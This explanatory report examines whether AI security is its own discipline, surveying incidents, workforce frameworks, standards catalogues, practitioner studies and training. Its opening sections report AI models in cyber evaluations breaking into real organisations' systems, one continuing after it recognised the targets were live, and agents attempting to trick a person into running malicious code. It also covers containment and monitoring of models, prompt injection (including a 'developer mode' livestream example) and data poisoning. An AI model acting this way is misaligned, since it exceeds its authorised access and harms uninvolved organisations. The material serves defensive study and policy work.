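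OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three cases in which a model had accessed a real organisation's systems (Xinhua, *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models*, 2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

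CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were live and continued the attack. Mythos 5 also found signs that it was on the open internet, but took a system date in 2026 as proof of a simulation. The third and newest model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Lin and colleagues' definition of a security problem requires an adversary, and all the adversaries they mention are people or groups of people. No person had set out to harm Hugging Face, so judged by intent, the break-in was a safety failure at OpenAI. For Hugging Face's staff it was an intrusion. They had started to contain it before they knew its cause, and waiting to find out whether it counted as security would not have helped them.

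The attack is also an odd fit for AI security in the sense of protecting AI systems, since an AI system was its source. The remedies planned in OpenAI's technical report come from both fields. They include tighter network controls, confined execution and regular security testing. They also include changes to how the company trains its models, audits of the models' alignment, and monitoring of their chains of thought, the text in which models work through a problem before answering.

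Disclosure split in a similar way. OpenAI reported the flaw in the package server to the supplier, as any vulnerability researcher would, and notified the owners of accounts that its models had entered on other services. It also commissioned an outside assessment of the models' behaviour from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. There is no settled practice for a developer whose model breaks into a stranger's computer, and Anthropic's case shows the difficulty. Xinhua reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything and that Anthropic told all three promptly. But The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that Anthropic had still not contacted one of them when it published.

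Anthropic later studied the incidents as an alignment question and ran newer models through a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that concerned the company. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The test therefore can't show what they would do on a real network they mistook for a simulation.

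### From Safety Institute to Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had founded the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

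"Security" here mostly means the security of the country and its citizens. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a chemical attack threatens the public, even though the chatbot may be working as its developer built it to. Much of the institute's remit therefore falls outside both AI security in the narrow sense and the unintended harm that Lin and colleagues call safety.

The institute does both of those as well. It helped run the 2025 experiment on poisoned training data, which was AI security by any definition, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. A year later it tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that they took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Scientific American's headline called this work "safety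 tests". Kyle had said that the institute's work would not change with its name, which seems to have been roughly right except on bias and free speech. Anyone reading its publications or applying for a job there has to look at the particular project to see which kind of security it means.

### The model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a way to manage these risks without first deciding which field they belong to. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he argues that companies should treat AI models as they treat employees with access to important systems. Even an honest employee may make a mistake or have a password stolen, so security teams already give people identities, limit their privileges and record what they do. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) made a similar comparison, warning that AI agents at work could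 become double agents without proper controls.

Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and starts with containment. Nobody can yet trace a model's output to particular weights or training data, so a company shouldn't rely on the model, or on its supplier's assurances, to keep within its limits. The controls have to sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them. Nadella traces this to a rule from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Several requirements follow:

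- Every meaningful action leaves a record that people can read and the model cannot change.
- No model is the only check on its own work.
- An authorised person can always pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task.
- The company tells those affected when a system fails, and shares with others which controls did not work.

Nadella also wants to see models' chains of thought, but doesn't consider them reliable evidence. Using a second model to monitor the first may help, though the company can end up using one system it doesn't understand to monitor another.

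Comparing AI models to insiders has an advantage over sorting by intent. An insider-risk programme uses much the same controls for the careless employee, the manipulated one and the thief, so security staff could apply them without knowing whether a model was attacked, misunderstood its instructions or pursued the wrong goal. Existing staff could do most of the work. Ordinary security management would then include part of what safety researchers call AI control, which means keeping a system within limits even if its goals are bad. Microsoft would benefit because it sells software for managing identities and permissions, but the argument holds whichever vendor a company uses.

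Models are harder to contain than employees. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters people, and few of them could take tens of thousands of actions in a weekend. A company may also run a thousand copies of one model that all share a weakness, which is a good reason to follow Nadella's advice and use more than one model. OpenAI had described its test environment as highly isolated, but the models got out through the one service they were allowed to use. Insider programmes designed for employees do not usually assume that an insider can find unknown flaws in the security controls.

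Containment also doesn't address many safety problems. It can stop a model from sending a file, for example, but cannot ensure that the model's advice is sound. In Anthropic's three incidents, containment had already failed because the internet connection was open each time, and only the research model stopped when it identified its target as real. A company that rents a model can restrict its permissions and monitor its actions, but whether the model would stop in that situation depends mostly on how the developer trained it.

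## How do standards and workforce frameworks classify AI security?

Standards bodies mostly treat AI security as an addition to existing cybersecurity work. The US government's main catalogue of cybersecurity work lists AI security as a subject that people in many jobs may need to know, rather than as a job of its own. Many technical standards for AI also extend older documents, although OWASP and the British government have published separate standards. Employers use these classifications to write job descriptions, and training companies use them to plan courses.

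### A subject without a job

The NICE framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity work that NIST first published in 2017, contains 2,211 short statements of tasks, knowledge and skills, such as "Skill in evaluating supplier trustworthiness". It groups them into work roles and competency areas. A work role is a set of tasks that someone is responsible for, and employers can use it to define a position. A competency area is a body of knowledge and skills that can belong to many roles.

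*NICE Framework Competency Areas* (Wetzel, 2023) explains when to use a work role and when to use a competency area. A work role describes work that many kinds of organisation already recognise. A competency area may cover an emerging field that has no roles yet, a capability that several roles share, or something fundamental to cybersecurity.

AI security has been a competency area since March 2024, when NIST introduced it as one of 11. *NICE Framework Competency Areas*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists cryptography, cloud security, operational technology and supply-chain risk among the others. Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment, for example in a power station. Wetzel had used operational technology as an example of a competency area in 2023, but NIST announced a work role for it in March 2025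 in *NICE Releases NICE Framework Components v2.0.0*. Supply-chain risk gained a work role in April 2026, according to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026).

AI security has not gained a role of its own. In January 2026 NIST invited comments on three proposed roles, covering supply-chain risk, general risk management and running training programmes. Only the supply-chain role appeared in the April release, which was still the current version in mid-2026. The summary of that release mentions an updated description of AI security, but this seems to be left over from the previous version, since NIST's *Change Logs* record no such update.

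AI security's lack of a role is only weak evidence that it is not a separate discipline. Cloud security has had its own certificates since 2010 and its job titles are common, yet it too is only a competency area. Application security, by contrast, has roles for secure software development and software security assessment. Operational technology gained a role a year after becoming a competency area, and supply-chain risk gained one after just over two years, so AI security may be the next to gain one.

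NIST may instead intend to spread the work across existing jobs. *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework* (Prebil, 2024) includes systems testing, research and privacy compliance among the roles that might draw on the AI competency area. NIST has also said it will write AI-related tasks for relevant roles, including new ones it might create, such as product security, but it has not published any so far. The four new tasks in the December 2025 release came with a revised role in cybercrime investigation, and the 17 in April 2026 came with the supply-chain role. NIST has therefore listed what people should know about AI security, but not which AI security tasks each role is responsible for.

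### From securing AI to using it securely

NIST has also changed its mind about what the subject is. The 2024 description, which CISA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security* reproduces, covered three abilities:

- securing AI against cyberattacks
- making sure it is adequately contained where people use it
- reducing the threat it poses when "it or its users have malicious intent".

The first of these is AI security in the usual sense. Containment failed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The third ability covers misuse and perhaps some of what safety researchers study.

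NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (December 2025) contains the new description, which covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, in a way that "maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks". It does not mention attackers or containment. It fits an office worker who knows not to paste customer records into a public chatbot fairly well, but it doesn't clearly describe the work of a researcher looking for poisoned training data.

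The change reflects a different plan for the competency area. In September 2024, Prebil presented the area as covering the cybersecurity of AI systems, while new statements for other roles would cover the use of AI in defence. By June 2025, when NIST's *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment* (2025) opened the draft list to comments, the agency wanted the area to provide a broad foundation in how AI and cybersecurity affect each other. The work roles would cover specialised work on protecting AI, as well as work that uses AI as a tool.

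This may suit a framework that many kinds of staff use, but it makes the label less informative, because a course that matches NICE's "AI Security" could mostly teach people to use AI products safely. A student would learn more about a course by checking which of NICE's statements it teaches than by reading a one-sentence description.

### Fifty-two old statements out of ninety

The December 2025 release also gave AI security its first list of knowledge and skill statements. NIST wrote 31 of the 70 knowledge statements (44%) and seven of the 20 skill statements (35%) for this release, though 20 skill statements are too few for the difference in percentages to mean much. The other 52 statements, or 58% of the total, were already in the framework.

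The count shows that NIST's drafters, who consulted experts and the public, expect someone learning AI security to need a good deal of what other cybersecurity staff already learn, but that they also found real gaps in that material. The list accounts for all the new skill statements in that release and all but three of the new knowledge statements. The supply-chain work role needed 35 new statements of all kinds, three fewer than AI security, so the amount of new content alone does not explain why AI security was not given its own role.

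The count doesn't show that 58% of AI security is old, because drafters who follow NIST's rules will reuse an old statement whenever its wording fits, even if the work it describes has changed. Judging a supplier's trustworthiness, for instance, is harder when the supplier sells a model and the buyer cannot inspect the training data. NIST's *Competency Areas Authoring Guide for Workforce Frameworks* (2023) tells drafters to work out with experts which existing statements apply and which new ones they need, and NIST removes duplicates when it finds them.

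The statements also vary greatly in scope, so one might take an afternoon to learn and another several years. In the same release, NIST deleted "Skill in implementing countermeasures", which had counted as a single statement, because it was too broad. An old statement may also be unfamiliar to an application security engineer, since the framework covers subjects such as law, digital forensics and management. Measuring the overlap with application security would require comparing the 90 statements with those in the two software security roles, then estimating how long an engineer would need to learn the rest.

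### AI roles in the US defence department

The US defence department has its own framework, which DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework* describes as drawing on the original NICE framework. It does include AI jobs. Isnor (2026), in *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, lists 76 work roles, five of which have AI in the title:

- AI and machine-learning specialist
- AI test and evaluation specialist
- AI risk and ethics specialist
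- AI adoption specialist
- AI innovation leader.

All five belong to the department's data and AI group. The cybersecurity group has 14 roles, including secure software assessor and vulnerability analyst, and none has AI in its title.

The test and evaluation specialist comes closest to an AI security job. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* lists tasks that include testing AI tools against adversarial attacks in realistic conditions, measuring their security and using statistics to test hypotheses. The specialist must know machine-learning theory, the threats to AI systems and the basics of network security. Security is only part of the job, which also includes testing for bias and studying how people use the system.

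NICE treats AI as a subject cybersecurity staff should learn about. The defence department has instead assigned the testing of AI under attack to people who evaluate AI. This suits testing a new model better than testing a finished product such as the email assistant. The department's cybersecurity staff may well check the software around a model, but the titles don't show who is responsible for the boundary between the model and that software.

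The grouping also affects when the department checks qualifications. The armed services began reporting on their cybersecurity staff in February 2025, but under Isnor's timetable they will not report on data and AI staff until the round tentatively due in January 2028.

### New entries in old catalogues

MITRE has added entries for AI to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue of software flaws it maintains. One from 2018 covers recognition systems that mishandle adversarial inputs. Entries from 2024 cover prompt injection and failure to check a generative model's output, and one from 2025 covers unsafe settings when running a model. AI-specific entries are a tiny minority of the more than 900 weaknesses in the catalogue, but many older entries, such as those on missing permission checks, also apply to AI products.

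The prompt injection entry, CWE-1427, covers software that builds prompts in a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. MITRE takes the application security view and classifies this weakness as a kind of command injection, which belongs to the same broad category as SQL injection. The classification reasonably describes what goes wrong, but David C's warning about the comparison with SQL injection applies to any developer who uses the classification to choose a fix.

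A companion catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives a number to each publicly disclosed flaw in a particular product. Flaws in AI products get numbers from the same series as flaws in web browsers and printers. EchoLeak, the flaw that let a stranger's email extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft describes it as AI command injection. The altered version of Amazon's coding assistant also received a number.

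CVE works well when a supplier can fix a product and tell customers which versions are affected. It works less well for a jailbreak that sometimes succeeds on several developers' models, because there may be no specific version to list. CVE therefore lists the flaws in AI products that most resemble software flaws, and a count of its AI entries would understate the number of other flaws.

### Separate lists of attacks

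OWASP keeps its list of risks for language-model applications separate from its older list for web applications. The newer list, which OWASP updated in August 2026, has its own editors, numbering and publication dates. Much of its subject matter is still familiar from application security. The 2025 edition included compromised suppliers, leaks of sensitive information and improper output handling. Improper output handling means passing a model's answer to other software without checking it, which can lead to ordinary cross-site scripting. The edition also had entries on poisoned data and on the databases that many applications search for text to add to a prompt.

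In December 2025 OWASP added a list of ten risks for agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools. Four would be familiar to an application security engineer: abuse of identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution and insecure communication between agents. Others relate more to how agents work. An attacker may redirect an agent's goal, or plant false information in its memory that affects what it does weeks later. An error can spread from one agent to the next, and people may trust an agent's explanation too readily. The tenth risk, rogue agents, covers agents that depart from their intended function, so it overlaps with AI safety.

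OWASP's advice for agents extends the old principle of least privilege with "least agency", which means giving an agent no more freedom to act on its own than the task requires. For example, an email assistant might have permission to send messages but still have to ask before sending one to a new address. An engineer who already applies least privilege could learn this quickly, though deciding how much freedom is safe requires some idea of how often the model goes wrong.

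MITRE ATLAS is harder to classify because it is a separate catalogue with its own identifiers and case studies, but MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK and took most of its attack stages from there, including reconnaissance, initial access and exfiltration (removing stolen data). Two stages are specific to AI. In one, the attacker gains some form of access to a model, perhaps just by opening an account with the company that runs it. In the other, the attacker prepares the attack on the model, for example by training a copy to practise on or crafting a deceptive input.

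If an intruder stole a password, found a model on the company's network and copied its weights, an investigator would need both catalogues. ATT&CK describes the password theft and the movement through the network in more detail, while ATLAS describes what the intruder can do with the model. Their shared layout helps an analyst move between them.

The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by Vassilev and colleagues more clearly treats AI security as a separate field. It classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2025) intended it to give other standards a common language.

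### Guidance that extends older standards

NIST mostly bases its guidance for organisations on documents that security teams already use. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, Ferraro (2026) describes the agency's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, as guidelines for "applying NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to organizations adopting artificial intelligence". That framework lists results that any organisation should aim for under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile keeps the headings, explains what each result means for AI and gives each one a suggested priority. For instance, an organisation that already keeps an inventory of its software would add its models and datasets.

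SP 800-218A, which NIST published in July 2024, is for people who develop AI models. It supplements the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer flaws. Most of the supplement adds AI recommendations to existing practices, such as protecting a model's weights as carefully as source code. It also adds a practice with no direct counterpart in the original framework, checking training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. The supplement also recommends training developers on the threats to AI models that are relevant to their roles. It covers developing models but not running them, so a company that only rents a model needs other guidance for most of its work.

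MITRE's *SAFE-AI* builds on NIST's standards and ATLAS. It helps organisations choose security controls and assess whether they work, and it identifies the threats that arise because AI systems depend on data and learn from it. It adds these threats to a process that many US government contractors already follow.

Extending an existing standard has a practical advantage even when the subject is quite new, because organisations have already bought tools, trained auditors and written contracts around it. A decision by NIST to add to its existing frameworks is therefore better evidence of who will manage AI security than of what they need to know. In Abbott's terms, the decision leaves the work within the jurisdiction of existing security managers, who may still have to hire specialists for some of it.

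### The UK code and the ETSI standard

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, separate from the code it was preparing for software in general. The government said AI needed its own code because it differs from other software, including in the risks of data poisoning and indirect prompt injection and in the way developers manage data.

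The code has 13 principles, which cover a system from design to disposal. Most of their headings could come from any security standard: assess threats, protect assets, secure the infrastructure and the supply chain, test, install updates and monitor the system. The requirements specific to AI appear in the details under these headings. For example, developers have to document their training data and prompts, and securely dispose of models as well as data. The code also recommends independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system, which implies that a general penetration tester may not be enough.

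ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. In January 2026, it announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which keeps the code's 13 principles.

| Document | Issuer | Extension or new |
|---|---|---|
| AI entries in CWE | MITRE | Extension |
| CVE numbers for AI products | CVE Program | Extension, in the same series as other products |
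| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | NIST | Extension of the Cybersecurity Framework |
| SP 800-218A | NIST | Extension of the Secure Software Development Framework |
| SAFE-AI | MITRE | Extension of NIST's standards, using ATLAS |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Separate catalogue modelled on ATT&CK |
| Top 10 for language-model applications | OWASP | New list in an old format |
| Top 10 for agents | OWASP | New list in an old format |
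| Taxonomy of adversarial machine learning | NIST | New |
| AI cybersecurity code of practice | UK government | New |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | New, based on the UK code |

NIST wrote a new document to describe attacks on machine learning, but extended existing ones to tell organisations how to manage those attacks. The UK code is the main exception to this pattern because it is a separate document, though it still contains a lot of ordinary security management.

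### What the UK code requires on training

Staff training is the subject of the code's first principle. An organisation that wants to comply has to do four things:

1. Include AI security in its cybersecurity training programme, and update the content regularly, for example when a serious new threat appears.
2. Tailor the training to each person's role and responsibilities.
3. Require all staff to keep up with the latest threats and weaknesses related to AI, and with ways of reducing them where these exist.
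4. Train developers in secure coding and system design specific to AI, including how to prevent flaws in models and algorithms as well as in the software around them.

The first requirement makes AI security part of an existing training programme, even though the code is a separate document. The last requirement is closer to specialist education, because an ordinary secure coding course does not cover flaws in a model. A machine-learning engineer, by contrast, may understand the model well but never have had to think about stolen login tokens.

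The code does not specify training hours, a syllabus, an exam or a qualification for any of these people. A company could probably meet the requirement for most of its staff with a short annual video and an occasional bulletin. For its developers, it would have to decide what "specific to AI" means and who is competent to teach it.

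## What do people who build AI know about security?

The UK code leaves companies to decide what to teach their developers, which depends on what those developers already know. Since about 2020, researchers have been asking developers what they know about security. Most knew machine learning well but had little training in attacks on it, and many thought that stopping such attacks was someone else's job. The samples are small and made up of volunteers, so the figures can't be generalized to the whole profession.

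### Confusing two kinds of security

For Microsoft's 2020 survey, reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In some smaller organisations, one person did both jobs. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, and none was a start-up.

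The count of 25 out of 28 organisations without the right tools seems to include three government bodies that did not answer properly, so 22 out of 25 is more reliable. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was busy with phishing and malware and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that the big technology companies had already tested their machine-learning libraries against such attacks, as they would expect of ordinary software. So in 2020, experienced security staff lacked this knowledge, as did the people who built the models.

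*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 15 people at European start-ups. Each participant drew the steps their company took to build and run a model, then marked where an attacker might interfere. Many switched from discussing attacks on the model to discussing ordinary security breaches, sometimes within a sentence. One began with evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module, when the researchers meant a behaviour planted through training data.

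A third, asked how an attacker could find out whether a particular record was in the training data, thought the attacker would have to log in to the company's computer. But an attacker may be able to do it by sending the model ordinary queries and studying the answers. A company that makes this mistake may protect its servers and still leave any customer able to carry out the attack.

Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned a measure that would make the model harder to attack, but often used it for another reason. One company, for example, retrained its model on inputs that had produced low-confidence outputs, in order to improve it. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack their models.

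The start-up staff saw the whole system more clearly than many academics do. Eleven described their work as a sequence of steps, and six mentioned several models or several such sequences, whereas most research papers attack one model in isolation. People who already think this way should find an application security engineer's questions familiar.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. While 82% said they knew about machine learning, only 34.5% said they knew about security, 28.7% about adversarial machine learning, and 17.3% about all three. These figures may be too high, because the researchers recruited partly from an online community for users of a toolkit that tests models against attack, and some people they approached declined because they felt they knew too little.

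The respondents often did not distinguish failures caused by an attacker from accidental ones. They reported real cases of evasion and poisoning, but seemed more worried about ordinary threats such as poor access control. People who already knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. Teaching may raise concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to seek out teaching.

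### Why defences go unused

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues asked 21 practitioners, mostly data scientists and data engineers, why they did not defend their models. They recruited participants on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

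The field produces more new material than anyone can read, so these practitioners mostly learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which hardly ever included attacks on models. Company security training covered things such as not leaving passwords on sticky notes. Three people had encountered the subject at university. All three could name a threat, but none could describe a concrete defence for a model or its data. Others had come across the subject by chance in podcasts and blogs, or found the research papers too hard to follow.

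Some people who had heard of the attacks misjudged them. One worked for a company that let customers query its models, but thought attackers could use adversarial examples only after breaking into its internal systems. Only one of the 21 tested models for such weaknesses before release, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards.

Some defences also reduce a model's accuracy, and a participant who built forecasting models said a bank would not accept that because it would lose money. The one participant who worked alongside specialists, on projects for US defence intelligence, thought an adequate defence required three or four very expensive people and millions of dollars a year. Some of this neglect was reasonable, because researchers had already broken many published defences and most companies had no evidence that anyone was attacking their models.

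### Developers who build on language models

These studies mostly concern people who trained their own models, often to make predictions or sort images. Many people now use tools that require little or no programming to build on a language model that someone else trained. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues interviewed 28 independent Chinese developers of AI agents, most of whom they found through the social networks Rednote and WeChat. Only one had a background in security or privacy.

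Only one developer brought up prompt injection without being asked, and compared it to attacks on databases. David C of the NCSC warns against that comparison, so even the best-informed answer could lead to the wrong fix. Eleven developers had never heard of risks such as evasion or the reverse engineering of a model when the interviewer named them. Eight recognised that someone might attack their product through its prompts, and one had seen it happen. A viewer of a live stream typed a comment containing the words "developer mode", told the AI presenter that it was a cat and ordered it to meow 100 times, and the presenter started meowing.

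The developers worried much more about wrong answers and harmful content. One was afraid that a child might read a book and then ask the product how to make a bomb. Zhang and colleagues treat this as confusing the model's limitations with security risks. A developer who thinks a content filter will also stop an attacker is making that mistake, but the worry about the child is sound, and a small developer has good reason to deal with it first.

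As at the start-ups, some protection was accidental. Ten of the 28 made their agents follow fixed steps because the models were unreliable when planning for themselves. Fixed steps can also limit what an attacker's text can make an agent do, much like the patterns Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. A developer who doesn't know this may remove them as soon as a more reliable model comes out.

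These developers learned from social media, friends, their users and AI chatbots. One had learned at a company training how to counter prompt injection. The sample excludes developers employed by companies, who may know more. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) describes interviews with AI developers in Europe. Zhang and colleagues report that those developers knew of advanced risks but struggled to put protections into practice. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of 15 people in industry, three said existing security measures could help make at least part of their AI robust. Participants also complained that a standard for assessing suppliers did not cover threats specific to AI, so they could not assure their clients that their AI was secure.

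### Someone else's job

Each group of interviews included people who expected others to secure the model.

| People interviewed | Whom some of them held responsible |
|---|---|
| Developers and security staff at 28 organisations (Siva Kumar and colleagues) | Companies that supply machine learning as a service |
| 15 people at start-ups (Bieringer and colleagues) | Clients, or other teams in the company |
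| 21 practitioners, mostly data scientists and data engineers (Mink and colleagues) | Security or IT staff, web developers, or the company's owner |
| 28 independent developers (Zhang and colleagues) | Platforms, large model developers, or users |

The reasons differed. The independent developers at first accepted responsibility for security because they worked alone, but ten later shifted some of it to others. One said that large companies such as OpenAI had more responsibility "because their companies are bigger". Nine put security off until the product had grown or someone threatened it. In the companies Mink and colleagues heard about, often nobody had assigned the work, and one participant said that defending a model was "not my problem".

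The way companies divide the work makes this worse. One team collects the poisoned data, a second might catch it when training the model, and a third runs the product where the damage appears. Several data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered or whether anyone had checked it. Some had no contact with their company's security staff, and one described the two groups as living in "two different sets of worlds".

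Experts do not fully agree on who is responsible for the security of AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered judgements from 272 experts and found a consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One anonymous participant called this "wrong-headed", because the weakness lies in the whole system and whoever deploys the model has to manage its security. An independent developer who leaves all security to the model's supplier agrees with the majority but may still connect the model to an unprotected database.

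### Do security professionals worry more?

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of professionals, followed by a test of a teaching exercise on students. The 12 survey participants all worked in security or machine learning. The researchers found them through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for Carnegie Mellon alumni. Five of the participants had run into a security problem in a machine-learning project.

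Seven participants kept up with new threats, chiefly through social media such as X and LinkedIn. They also mentioned blogs and online courses, and one read papers from the SaTML conference. Nobody mentioned capture-the-flag exercises, but the question was open-ended and did not refer to them. To improve security, some wanted companies to hire experts, and others wanted companies to train machine-learning engineers.

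Kakkad and colleagues conclude that people with a background in security are more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but their data do not support this. They measured concern by asking how relevant security is to machine learning. One of the seven people with some education in security answered "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without any.

The statistics are also wrong. Fisher's exact test, which they used, asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least as unlikely as the one observed. Four of the 12 people answered "extremely relevant", seven "moderately relevant" and one just "relevant". The five without security education gave three, one and one of these answers. The probability of exactly this split is

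C(4,3) × C(7,1) × C(1,1) / C(12,5) = 28/792 ≈ 0.035

where C(4,3) is the number of ways to choose three people out of four. Kakkad and colleagues stopped there and called the result significant because it was below 0.05. The test also requires adding the probabilities of the three less likely splits, which brings the total to 57/792, or about 0.07. The other two results they called significant change much more.

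| Background compared with the relevance rating | Published value | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Years of experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the three is significant. But a survey of only 12 people could miss a real difference, so it doesn't show that background is irrelevant either.

### Teaching with a poisoned chatbot

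For the second part, Kakkad and colleagues recruited 15 Carnegie Mellon students who described themselves as enthusiasts for security or capture-the-flag contests. Ten specialised in information security and only two in AI. About 93% had played in such contests before, but only one had learned anything about adversarial machine learning from them. The students had 15 minutes for each of two challenges set at a fictional bakery, and answered questions before and after.

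In the first challenge, students typed in sentences to teach a program to match them to six kinds of product, with no attack involved. They won the flag when the program's confidence passed 80% for every test sentence. In the second, the program had become a chatbot that took customers' orders and kept learning from their messages. The student played a saboteur who knew how it worked and had access to its training data, and had to send it misleading messages until it mistook the bakery's best-selling cookie for something else. This is data poisoning through ordinary user messages, as happened to Microsoft's Tay.

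Twelve of the 15 students solved the first challenge and none solved the second, although 53% said 15 minutes had been enough time for the second. Afterwards, more students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning did not change, and they became slightly less enthusiastic about capture-the-flag exercises as a way to learn security.

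These results concern attitudes, so they cannot show that anyone learned how to poison a model or protect one. Kakkad and colleagues asked the students whether the challenges had improved their knowledge of adversarial machine learning but did not report the answers, which would be weak evidence anyway because students were judging their own learning. They did not test knowledge before and after the challenges, and they had no comparison group that spent the hour reading about poisoning instead. Students who failed the second challenge may still have learned something from trying, but the study could not detect it.

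The choice of students limits the result further. They already enjoyed breaking into practice systems, and the exercise may not interest a data scientist who thinks of security as another field as easily. It also offers little to people who build on language models. Kakkad and colleagues call the chatbot generative AI, but it ran on a support vector machine, an older technique that sorts inputs into categories, so it could not teach students about prompt injection. A better trial would recruit machine-learning engineers, give half of them the exercise and half a written lesson, and a month later ask all of them to find the poisoned examples in a new dataset.

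### A specialist, or better-trained builders?

Ignorance of security among people who build AI is poor evidence that AI security is a separate discipline. Web developers who wrote SQL injection flaws often didn't know about such flaws either, and application security developed partly to help them. Ignorance among security staff would be better evidence, but of these studies only the 2020 interviews covered it directly, and they took place before language models were widely used.

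The studies can support a case for specialists. Builders have deadlines, their employers reward accuracy, and many do not think of security as their work. Someone else therefore has to be responsible for it, preferably a person who can trace poisoned data from the team that collects it to the product it damages. Mink and colleagues recommend such a role, and suggest that companies unable to afford one have a member of their security team learn more about machine learning. But they also cite research on ordinary software showing that developers may leave security to the designated expert and stop thinking about it themselves.

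The same evidence can support making security part of every builder's basic training. Data scientists decide every week which data to use and who can query a model, and a specialist may never hear of most of these decisions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) attributes much of practitioners' difficulty in judging their own systems to how little universities teach about security. Mink and colleagues want it taught in introductory undergraduate courses, to reach students who would never choose a security class. But the three participants who had studied it at university could not describe a defence, so a lecture on famous attacks would not be enough. Training also doesn't give builders the time or authority to act on what they learn.

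The two approaches are compatible, and a large company could afford both. An independent developer may have no employer to hire a specialist and no course to attend. The developers Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted platforms to provide protection, such as automatic detection and encryption of sensitive data. Many of the practitioners in the 2023 interviews wanted defences built into the libraries they already used. Web frameworks already protect developers from SQL injection in this way. A platform could not do the same for prompt injection, but it could restrict what each new agent may do by default.

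## What public training exists, and what does it teach?

Developers can learn a good deal about AI security for free. Most of the free material teaches how to attack a chatbot. Much less covers how to design a safer one, protect training data or investigate a break-in. Universities teach far more of the machine learning, but their programs take a year or two and aren't free.

### Browser labs

PortSwigger makes Burp Suite, a tool for testing web applications, and runs a free academy where people practise on deliberately vulnerable websites. Four of its labs involve language models. A learner's *Walkthrough* lists their subjects as a chatbot with too much power, ordinary flaws in the tools a chatbot can call, indirect prompt injection through content that users post, and model output that a web page displays without checking. The labs suit web developers and testers. The first requires only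 a little SQL, but the last is hard to follow without some knowledge of cross-site scripting.

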